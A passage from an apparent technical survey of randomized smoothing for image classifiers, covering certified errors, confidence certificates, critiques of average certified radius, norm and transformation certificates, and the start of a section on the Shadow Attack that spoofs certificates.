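The vote shares give a tighter limit than the two radii. Cohen and colleagues mention a result, published by others soon after theirs, that for any class σΦ⁻¹(vote share) changes by at most one unit per unit of ℓ2 distance. At σ = 0.5, the dog photograph has 90% of the votes for "dog" and 6% for "wolf". An attacker who wants 99% of the votes for "wolf" must raise the value for "wolf" from −0.78 to 1.16, which requires a distortion of at least 1.94. The two radii alone give a limit of 0.64 + 1.16 = 1.80. An attacker therefore does best to start from a source image that already gives the target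 class many votes. If the source has a certified radius near zero, the rule requires a distortion of little more than R′.

A verifier who sees only the altered image cannot apply this rule, because it requires x and R, which the verifier does not have. The verifier can conclude from R′ only that any source image with a different label lies at least R′ away. The verifier also cannot see the distortion. A distortion of 1.94, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. If R′ is larger, the attacker must make a larger change, but R′ does not let the verifier tell whether anyone has made one.

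A verifier can conclude more from a certificate if they know that no attacker can change an image by more than some distance ε. If the received image has a certified radius above ε, any original it was altered from lies inside the certified ball, so g gives both images the same label and the attack has not changed the prediction. That label may still be wrong, as Cullen and colleagues stress, because g may misclassify the original too. The limit ε is also an assumption about the attacker that nobody can check by examining the image.

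### Certified errors on unaltered images

Smoothed classifiers make many mistakes even without an attack. On ImageNet, the standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. For each remaining image, CERTIFY either returned a wrong label with a radius or abstained.

Published results do not separate these two outcomes. The closest figure is for PREDICT, which returned the wrong label 30% of the time at σ = 0.25. But PREDICT can return a class with less than half the votes, where CERTIFY would abstain, so the share of certified errors was probably lower than 30%.

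The radii of the wrong predictions are also missing, because tables of certified accuracy count only correct predictions. The tables do allow a worst-case calculation of the share of certified predictions that are correct. At σ = 0.25, 49% of the images were classified correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. If all 33% that were not classified correctly had received wrong labels with radii of at least 0.5, 49 of every 82 predictions certified to that radius would be correct, or 60%. The same calculation gives lower shares at the other noise levels.

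| Noise level | Standard accuracy | Wrong or abstained | Radius r | Certified accuracy at r | Lowest possible share of correct labels among predictions certified to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 33% | 0.5 | 49% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% | 1.0 | 37% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 56% | 3.0 | 12% | 18% |

The real shares are almost certainly higher, since some of these images led to abstentions and many errors must have smaller radii. The published tables don't make clear how much higher. Lecuyer and colleagues directly measured 93.9% on CIFAR-10, but that figure gives little guidance because it applies to a radius of only 0.05 and relies on a looser bound.

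Across classifiers with different noise levels, larger radii accompany lower accuracy. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at noise levels σ from 0.12 to 3.0. As the noise increased, the mean radius of the correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. When they counted each misclassified image as zero, the mean peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. Dividing the second mean by the first gives the accuracy, which fell from about 82% to 18%, so the classifier with the largest radii was also wrong most often.

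Within a single classifier, the relation may well be reversed, with larger radii for easier images. Anyone with labelled test images can check this without more sampling, because CERTIFY has already computed the radius of every prediction, right or wrong. Users need to know what share of the predictions certified to a radius of at least r are correct. This share would describe ordinary images like those in the test set, but an attacker could choose inputs for which far fewer predictions are correct.

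### Unanimous votes and unconfident voters

The vote also discards the scores behind f's predictions. Most networks give each class a score between 0 and 1, and people often read the top score as the network's confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) notes that ordinary smoothing counts a vote with a score of 0.51 the same as one with a score of 0.99. If f picks "wolf" over "dog" on all 100,000 noisy copies with a score of 0.51 each time, "wolf" gets the largest radius that sampling allows, even though f only narrowly favored it on each copy.

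Kumar and colleagues compared confidence scores with certified radii for two of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers at σ = 0.25. The two measures were hardly correlated on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii. Kumar and colleagues explain that a classifier can fail because of an attack or because it has not learned enough about the image to be sure, and the radius addresses only attacks.

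Their remedy is to average the scores and certify that the average for the predicted class stays above a chosen threshold. A simple version treats the average as a vote share. If f gives the top class a score of 0.55 on every copy, the worst case consistent with that average is a network that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. The average is therefore guaranteed to stay above one half only up to a radius of 0.13σ.

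Their stronger method uses the whole distribution of scores. It divides the range of scores into steps s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ and computes a lower bound pⱼ on the probability that a noisy copy scores at least sⱼ. It then applies the Gaussian shift from the proof of the radius formula to each step. With s₀ = 0, the average score after a change δ is at least

Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The radius is the largest ‖δ‖ that keeps this sum above the threshold, and a computer finds it numerically. In the example with a constant score of 0.55, each step up to 0.55 has probability 1. With exact probabilities, the sum therefore stays at 0.55 for any δ and the radius is unlimited, but in practice sampling error keeps the radius finite.

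This method gives the user a confidence score that small changes to the input cannot lower by more than a known amount. But the scores come from f, and networks can give high scores to wrong labels, so a high certified score does not show that the label is right. Measuring how often a given score goes with a correct label again requires labelled data.

### How certified accuracy uses the label

Certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A change smaller than r cannot make g's prediction wrong on any of these images, provided the true label stays the same. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on g's accuracy on the same test images under any attack smaller than r.

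Certified accuracy is a property of the classifier and the test set, and a user can easily misapply it to a single output. A certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 means that the classifier will correctly label and certify to that radius about half of new images like those tested. The chance that a prediction certified to that radius is right is instead the share of correct labels among such predictions, which is at least 60% for the same classifier by the calculation above.

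The published figures are slightly too high for another reason. CERTIFY can return a radius that is too large, so Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy. They derive a correction for this. If a share a of m test images is correct and apparently certified, then with probability 1 − ρ the exact certified accuracy is at least

(1/(1 − α)) · (a − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

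For Cohen and colleagues' 500 ImageNet images, with a = 0.49 and both α and ρ at 0.001, the corrected figure is 48.0%. They consider the difference negligible and report the uncorrected figures. The choice of test images adds more uncertainty. With only 500 images, a result near 49% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which the correction does not cover.

Tables that list the best result at each radius can also mislead. Cohen and colleagues' headline certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0 come from different classifiers, one with σ = 0.25 and the other with σ = 1.0. An operator has to choose one noise level, and at σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is only 38%.

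### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy has risen greatly since 2019, mainly because of diffusion models that remove the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) fine-tunes such a system. The table compares its certified accuracy on ImageNet with Cohen and colleagues' results. A dash marks radii beyond the sampling limit.

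| System | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | – | – | – |
| 2025, σ = 0.5 | 76% | 68% | 59% | 49% | – | – | – |
| 2019, σ = 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| 2025, σ = 1.0 | 67% | 62% | 53% | 47% | 39% | 32% | 22% |

Higher accuracy also raises the lowest possible share of certified predictions that are correct. For predictions certified to radius 3.0 at σ = 1.0, this minimum rises from 18% to 40%. The 2025 system still misclassifies or abstains on a third of unaltered images at this noise level.

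Another approach avoids running a separate diffusion model on every noisy copy. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a single network to represent noisy and cleaner versions of an image alike and then classify it in one pass. On ImageNet they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with 85 times less computation. Both these gains and those from fine-tuning are measured against diffusion systems, so they do not show which of the two approaches is better.

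*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the best methods in an established benchmark at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, its results are competitive with the leading ones, and its method runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion systems, one of which took more than 25 minutes per image.

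Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with close to a tenth of the computation. Their method runs the network once, approximates how noise would shift its final scores, and draws samples from the approximate distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers sampling error but not approximation error, so their figures are not directly comparable with results based on f's actual votes.

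Deterministic certification, the main alternative to smoothing, limits how fast a network's output can change and needs no random samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with billions of parameters, and argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. That argument concerns α, the allowed probability of a false certificate, rather than whether the predicted label is correct. A deterministic certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is constant, so a wrong label can still receive one.

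### Average certified radius

Many researchers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set with every misclassified image counted as zero. The average therefore takes the true label into account. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, but curves with very different shapes can have the same area.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed papers on smoothing at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Of the ten that tuned or designed their own models and claimed the best results to date, seven based the claim on average certified radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

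Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an average certified radius above any chosen number, given enough votes per image. All its votes agree, so its radius is the largest that sampling allows, and this maximum grows without limit as the number of votes increases. Images from other classes count as zero in the average, but the images in the predicted class can still raise it above any chosen number.

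The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because the radius grows slowly with the number of votes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 votes per image, the model that labels everything "cat" has an average certified radius of 0.19. The simplest noise-trained network reaches 0.56, and CAT-RS, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reaches 0.757. The "cat" model would need more than 10⁵⁰ votes per image to match CAT-RS.

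The problem appears much sooner with only two classes. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always predicts the same class and is right half the time. The other labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, so its smoothed prediction is always right. Which classifier ranks higher depends on the number of votes.

| Votes per image | Always the same class | Correct on 90% of copies | Higher average |
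|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | Always the same class |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | Correct on 90% of copies |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | Always the same class |

With more than 200 votes, the constant classifier always scores higher than the classifier that is always right. At 100,000 votes, the scores are 1.91 and about 1.26. Certified accuracy is more informative than this single score because users can compare the classifiers at the radius that matters to them. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy is 100% for the accurate classifier and 50% for the constant one. At radius 1.5, the accurate classifier drops to zero, while the constant one remains at 50%.

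### The neglect of hard images

The average also rises when f improves on images that are already easy. At σ = 1, raising the probability that f gives the true label to a noisy copy from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.1. Raising this probability from zero to 0.76 on a hard image adds about as much, but raising it only to 0.49 adds nothing, because the true label still lacks a majority.

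Sun and colleagues looked for this bias in six training methods. On CIFAR-10, the methods designed to improve on plain noise training left more images with a true-label share near 1, but also more with a share near 0. The researchers also measured how strongly images influence training by the size of the gradient, the adjustment an image prompts in the network's parameters. The average gradient from easy images was 0.45 times as large as that from hard ones under plain noise training, and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS. They warn that a face recognition model could have a high average certified radius while consistently failing on some people's faces.

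An image whose true label gets almost none of the votes is also likely to produce a certified error. If most of the votes go to the same wrong label, the error gets a large radius. Training methods that enlarge the radii of correct predictions may therefore enlarge those of wrong predictions too. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

As a demonstration, they changed plain noise training to openly favour easy images. Partway through training, they discarded the hard images. They then showed the network the remaining images more often the larger their radii were, and searched for noise that would mislead the network while keeping the noise's ℓ2 norm unchanged. The results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 were as follows.

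| Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy at r = 0 | Certified accuracy at r = 0.5 | Certified accuracy at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 27.1% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 29.0% |

The network with the highest average certified radius had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the same recipe recovered between 85% and 97% of the gain in average certified radius from years of research.

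In a separate set of runs at this noise level, the search for misleading noise alone lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 63.4%, while discarding hard images alone raised it to 68.4%. Discarding hard images was therefore not the main cause of the lost accuracy. The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but their evidence shows that the average hides the accuracy lost at small radii to achieve those gains.

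They propose two replacements. The first, for when everyone uses the same number of votes and the same α, is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels. The second, for when these settings vary, is to report the whole distribution of vote probabilities, estimated from a large sample such as 100,000 votes. One model is then better than another under any settings if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its images has a vote probability of at least p.

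In their plots, these probabilities are the true label's share of the votes, so this measure also leaves out how the wrong votes divide among the other classes. A curve of the share of test images that are misclassified and certified to at least r, together with certified accuracy, would show how often a certified label is right.

### Classes that shrink as the noise grows

An overall accuracy figure can also hide large differences between classes. In Mohapatra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the classifier at σ = 0.12 recognised 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1.0, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Their averages over repeated runs show the gap between classes widening as σ increases.

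| Noise level | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The cat images that g misses receive another label, or none if the procedure abstains. If many of them receive the same label, certificates for that label will be wrong more often than the overall accuracy suggests. A user should therefore check how often certified labels are correct for each predicted class.

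The cause is geometric. Suppose f gives class 1 to points on the number line between −1 and 1, and class 2 to all others. For an input near the edge of this interval, more than half of the noisy copies can land outside it, so g gives class 2 to some points that f assigns to class 1. At σ = 1, g's class 1 region runs only from −0.93 to 0.93, and at σ = 1.4 from −0.48 to 0.48. Above σ = 1.48, more than half of the noisy copies land outside even when the input is zero, so g never predicts class 1. In many dimensions, a class region can disappear at much lower noise levels. With d pixel values, the noise has a typical length of σ√d, so a class region shaped like a ball of radius r disappears once σ exceeds about r/√d.

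Mohapatra and colleagues prove that bounded regions of this kind shrink, and Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) add that unbounded regions expand in their place. Training f on noisy images does not necessarily prevent this, but without such training the effect is extreme. When Mohapatra and colleagues used σ = 0.5 to smooth a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images, accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one class, which made the smoothed network close to the model that labels everything "cat".

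One remedy is to use less noise near the border between classes and more noise far from it, but Súkeník and colleagues show that earlier certificates of this kind lacked a valid proof. The original theorem assumes the same σ at the source and the altered image. If σ differs, f may distinguish noisy copies of the two images by the length of the noise alone. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, that length is about 27.7 and varies by only about 0.35, so even a 5% reduction in σ is easy to detect.

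Súkeník and colleagues calculate how much the noise level can vary between inputs while a certificate remains valid. For a CIFAR-10 image with a top-class probability of 0.999, certifying a radius of 1 requires every input within that distance to use at least 95.3% of the image's own noise level. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. They built a version of smoothing that respects such limits and found that it reduced some of the problems of constant noise, but they think it needs further improvement.

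## Choosing the norm and the radius

An ℓ2 certificate covers every image within distance R of the input, whatever those images show. People label images by what they show, so this ball can fail to match their judgement in two ways, and both can happen at the same radius. The ball may be so large that the true label changes somewhere inside it, which makes a constant prediction wrong there, or so small that it excludes changes that look harmless.

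### When the true label changes inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. They assume a labelling oracle, in practice a group of people, that gives every image its true label or marks it as having none. Their definitions apply to any classifier, an image x that it labels correctly, and a limit ε on the size of a change.

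- A **sensitivity-based adversarial example** is an image within ε of x that the classifier labels differently from x. The definition assumes that such a small change leaves the true label as it was.
- An **invariance-based adversarial example** is an image within ε of x that the classifier labels the same as x, although its true label is now a different class.

A certificate rules out sensitivity-based adversarial examples up to radius R, but it can guarantee that invariance-based ones exist. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If g labels x correctly and R is larger than ε*(x), the certified ball contains an image with a different true label, which g provably mislabels.

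Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly stable but completely vulnerable to invariance-based examples. They also show both instability and excessive invariance in a single accurate model, which distinguishes points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The model computes a point's length from only 490 of the coordinates, yet it classifies nearly all test points correctly.

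An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere and move some of its length into the ten missing coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the computed length falls and the prediction flips. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and add length in the missing coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, without changing the prediction. Testing inner points only for sensitivity would reveal no fault.

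### Why no distance fits exactly

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with its own true label than to any image with a different one. They call the absence of this property distance–oracle misalignment. Suppose the nearest image of another class is ε* away from x, and some image of x's own class is further away. Then no certified radius works for both images, because a radius of ε* or less leaves the second image outside the ball, where the classifier may mislabel it, while a larger radius brings the first image inside, where it gets the same label as x.

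Their Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof runs in both directions.

1. Given an aligned distance, store one labelled image per class and give each new image the label of the nearest stored one. The stored image of the right class is always the nearest, so this classifier never errs.
2. Given a perfect classifier, set the distance between two images to 0 if it labels them the same and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

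The definition is strict, since it requires a photograph of a dog to be closer to every other photograph of a dog than to any photograph of a cat. A certificate needs only a radius within which no true label changes. Researchers can meet this requirement by choosing a small enough radius, but the certificate then leaves many harmless changes uncovered.

### Digits that change class within a certified radius

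Tramèr and colleagues tested the problem on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models were already strongly robust to large changes. They measured most changes with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value.

To alter a digit automatically, the researchers searched the training images of other classes for one that resembled it. They let the training images be rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%, none of which should change a digit's label. They then blended the match into the original, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced this pixel limit.

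Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With changes limited to 0.4, 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones succeeded. People hardly ever disagreed on the unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran a certified model on the altered digits. Its certificate guaranteed that 87% of test digits would keep their correct label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The model matched the human labels on about 60% of the automated examples (63% in the detailed results) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, about chance level for ten digits. It still returned the original test label for 96% of the automated examples. The proof was sound, but many of the alterations had changed which digit people saw.

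This model's certificate came from bound propagation, not randomized smoothing. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, the range of values a network can produce when every pixel varies within its limit. The experiment therefore shows the effects an overly large certified radius can have, but it does not test smoothing.

Uncertified defences had the same weakness. Binary-ABS, a model designed for digits, kept 60% accuracy under standard attacks of size 0.4. On the successful automated examples of that size, its labels matched people's only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Agreement with people fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger changes. Even a network trained against changes below 0.1 did worse on these examples than an undefended one.

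Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because MNIST varies too little. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so images halfway between two classes rarely occur. A network can then rely on features that predict the label in the dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust.

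Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to correct the fault through training. Ordinary adversarial training cut a digit network's accuracy on hand-made invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%, but raised its accuracy on sensitivity-based examples from zero to 88.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave accuracies of 71.0% and 79.0%, respectively.

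That compromise depended on ten people labelling 500 altered digits. In a related run, accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9% with labels assigned by the algorithm that made the examples, but stayed at 95.0% with human labels. These results come from one small network and 100 test examples, but they suggest that the correction has to come from human labels.

### Objects in photographs

In ImageNet photographs, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry, changes with ℓ2 sizes of 19 and 22. Random noise of the same size left the photographs looking unchanged, so no single ℓ2 radius can separate changes that replace the object from changes that don't.

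With 100,000 votes at σ = 1, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.81, far smaller than these. Certifying a radius of 19 would require a σ of about 5, five times the full brightness range, and every vote would have to be for the same class. Tramèr and colleagues did not test a smoothed classifier, and there seems to be no published demonstration of this failure on one.

This failure could still occur with small objects. A distant bird that covers 4 by 4 pixels has 48 colour values, and changing each by half the brightness range is an ℓ2 change of only 3.5. If a classifier recognised the photograph by its background, its prediction of "bird" could therefore be certified at a radius that includes images with no bird. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, an ℓ2 change of at most 4.5. A smoothed digit classifier would need a σ of about 1.2 and unanimous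 votes to certify a radius of 4.5.

A radius therefore means little until someone compares it with distances in the data. As Cullen and colleagues note, a radius of 2 might include every other image in one dataset and none in another. One simple check uses the closest pair of labelled images from different classes. If g labels one of them correctly with a radius larger than the distance between them, it must be wrong about the other. That distance is only an upper limit on a sensible radius because, as the altered digits show, there may be closer images of another class outside the dataset.

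### From ℓ2 to other norms

An attacker does not have to keep the perturbation's ℓ2 norm small. Cullen and colleagues give a rule for converting a certificate from one norm to another. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R implies the following.

- It covers every change whose ℓ∞ norm is below R/√d, because d changes of size c have an ℓ2 norm of c√d.
- It covers every change whose ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is below R, because the ℓ2 norm is never larger than the ℓ1 norm.

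Robustness tests commonly limit changes to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, or eight brightness steps per value. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so covering all such changes takes an ℓ2 radius of √150,528 × 8/255, or 12.2. That is more than three times the largest radius available at σ = 1. The next table converts in the other direction.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed change per value, ImageNet | Guaranteed change per value, CIFAR-10 |
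|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 steps | 2.3 steps |
| 1.91 (limit at σ = 0.5) | 1.3 steps | 8.8 steps |
| 3.81 (limit at σ = 1) | 2.5 steps | 17.5 steps |

CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 is enough to cover changes of up to 8/255 in every value. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 does not guarantee stability even if every value changes by only 1/255. Cullen and colleagues observe more generally that many certified radii are too small to rule out attacks that nobody could see.

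Using a larger ball doesn't solve the problem, because the radius of 12.2 that covers faint changes across the whole photograph also covers changing every pixel in a 14 by 14 patch by half the brightness range, which is enough to remove a small object. Cullen and colleagues recommend designing certificates for the attack that matters instead of converting them from another norm. They also say that combining certificates for several norms might cover more, though this would require more resources.

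### Rotation, colour and lighting

Some ordinary changes to a photograph have very large norms. Brightening a whole ImageNet photograph by one step has a norm of 1.5, so brightening it by three steps exceeds the largest radius at σ = 1. Adding five steps to the red values alone has a norm of 4.4, and adding a smooth gradient that rises from zero at one edge to ten steps at the other has a norm of 8.8. Rotation also has a large norm because it moves every outline, so pixels near an edge switch between the brightness of the object and that of the background.

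These changes can defeat a classifier without a careful search. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in *TSS* that random brightness shifts of up to 40% reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy from 74.4% to about 20%. A 40% shift has an ℓ2 size of 155, about forty times the largest radius at σ = 1. The Shadow Attack, covered in the next section, also uses smooth changes with a large norm.

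### Certificates for chosen transformations

The pixel change from a rotation can have a large norm, but a rotation has only one parameter, the angle. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) therefore adds the noise to the parameter instead of the pixels. The smoothed classifier transforms the image by many random amounts and returns the most common label. The proof works as before if applying two transformations in a row is the same as applying one by the sum of their amounts. The same formula then gives a radius in units of the parameter. For example, if the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the top class gets 99% of the votes, the prediction stays the same under any uniform shift of up to 0.47 of the brightness range.

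Rotation does not meet this condition. Rotating an image involves estimating each new pixel value by averaging neighbouring old ones, so two rotations of 15 degrees give a slightly different image from one of 30 degrees. For the same reason, rotating a rotated image back does not restore the original. A certificate computed around the rotated image therefore does not guarantee anything about the label of the original.

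Fischer and colleagues bound the ℓ2 size of this interpolation error and add a second, ordinary layer of smoothing inside the first to absorb it. One version of their method reconstructs a set that contains every possible original of a received image and computes the bound from that set. This gives a guarantee for the individual image but takes a lot of computation. A faster version estimates the error from training images, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. They certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for half of the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

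TSS, short for transformation-specific smoothing, covers more than ten transformations, including rotation and scaling, and combinations of them. For brightness, contrast, blur and shifts in position, it adds noise to the transformation's parameters. Because blur can only be added, Li and colleagues found that exponential noise certifies more than Gaussian noise for this transformation.

1. Transform the image by many closely spaced amounts, such as several hundred angles.
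2. Compute an ordinary ℓ2 certificate around each transformed copy.
3. Bound the ℓ2 distance between any intermediate angle and the nearest sampled one.
4. Certify the whole range if every copy receives the same class and every radius is larger than that bound.

On 500 ImageNet test images, the share that TSS both classified correctly and certified was as follows.

| Transformation | Range | Certified and correct |
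|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% |
| Shift in position | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% |

The brightness result is impressive compared with the three steps that are enough to leave the region covered by an ℓ2 certificate. The rotation and scaling results are less convincing. Under the strongest scaling attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the undefended network classified 49.8% of the images correctly and the TSS network 36.4%. The certificate reduced accuracy more than those attacks did, although a stronger attack could lower the undefended figure.

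*General Lipschitz* (2023) extends this kind of certificate to combined transformations, such as gamma correction (a nonlinear brightness adjustment) with a contrast change, and improves on earlier results for most of the transformations tested. All these methods require the defender to name the transformations in advance and choose a range within which the label stays the same. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so the range of rotations has to be smaller than that.

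### Noise shaped by neighbouring images

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, estimate from the data how similar images vary, so they don't have to name the transformations. They assume that natural images lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values.

1. Find the 500 training images nearest to the input in ℓ2 distance.
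2. Compute the main directions in which those neighbours differ, and the variance λ along each direction.
3. Draw Gaussian noise with variance σ²λ along each direction and none elsewhere.
4. Count the votes and compute r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the usual lower bound on p_A.

Dividing the coordinate along each direction by √λ makes the noise equally wide in every direction, so the standard theorem applies in the rescaled coordinates. In pixel space, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λ along each direction, so it is longer where the neighbours vary more.

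In the main test, a network classified whether 100 celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset showed a smile. Niazi and colleagues used only 100 votes per certificate and did not retrain the network on noisy images, which puts ordinary smoothing at a disadvantage. Ordinary smoothing also adds much more noise at the same σ. At σ = 1, the typical length of its noise was 388, compared with 60 for manifold smoothing. They therefore added two comparisons with the same total noise as manifold smoothing, one spread over all pixel directions and one spread evenly over the neighbours' directions. The table gives the share of portraits that each method classified correctly and certified.

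| σ | Ordinary smoothing | Equal noise, all directions | Equal noise, neighbours' directions | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, most of the apparent gain over ordinary smoothing comes from using less noise. At σ = 1, nearly all of it comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions. Scaling the noise by the variance adds only a few points at either value of σ.

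The method also labelled the parts of a face better than ordinary smoothing did. At σ = 0.5, 84% of pixels were both correct and certified, compared with 27% for ordinary smoothing. Certifying one portrait with 500 neighbours took 21 to 265 seconds, depending mainly on the search for neighbours. Niazi and colleagues caution that ℓ2 distance finds meaningful neighbours more reliably among aligned portraits than among ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

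The certificate is narrower than the accuracy figures suggest. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 of 150,528 directions and has no thickness in the others, so changing a single pixel will almost always move the image outside it. The guarantee also assumes that the shape of the noise stays fixed when the input changes. But a system that received an altered portrait would find that portrait's neighbours and use different noise. Súkeník and colleagues' warning about noise that varies with the input therefore applies, and the certificate does not establish that the system would give both portraits the same label.

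The true label can again change within the certified region. The method picks neighbours without regard to their labels, so smiling and unsmiling faces can both shape the noise. Niazi and colleagues report that the noise visibly altered smiles and opened or closed mouths. If the region extends far enough in a direction that alters the smile, it contains faces with the other true label, and a constant prediction is wrong for them.

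These certificates also don't establish that the predicted class is correct. Niazi and colleagues report abstentions separately in their CelebA results, so we can count the certified errors. At σ = 0.2 and above, ordinary smoothing never abstained and classified 45% of the portraits correctly, so the other 55% received certificates for the wrong class. At σ = 1, it labelled essentially every face "no smile" with the largest radius that 100 votes allow. Manifold smoothing did far better, but at noise levels up to σ = 1 it still certified the wrong class for about 4% to 8% of the portraits.

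## Testing with large, smooth perturbations

Smoothed classifiers certify some wrong labels even without an attack. In 2020, Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein tested whether an attacker could produce certificates for wrong labels. Their paper, *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack, which lightens and darkens an image in broad, smooth patches.

### Three conditions for a spoofed certificate

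The attack starts from a source image that the classifier labels correctly. To succeed, the altered image has to meet three conditions.

- It looks like the source image to a person.
- The smoothed classifier g gives it a wrong label.
- The certification procedure returns a large radius for that label.

An ordinary adversarial example only has to be hard to notice and misclassified. This attack must also obtain a certificate for the wrong class. That makes the change harder to hide, because the distortion must be at least the sum of the certified radii of the original and perturbed images. The attacker therefore needs a change that is large in the ℓ2 norm and still hard to notice.

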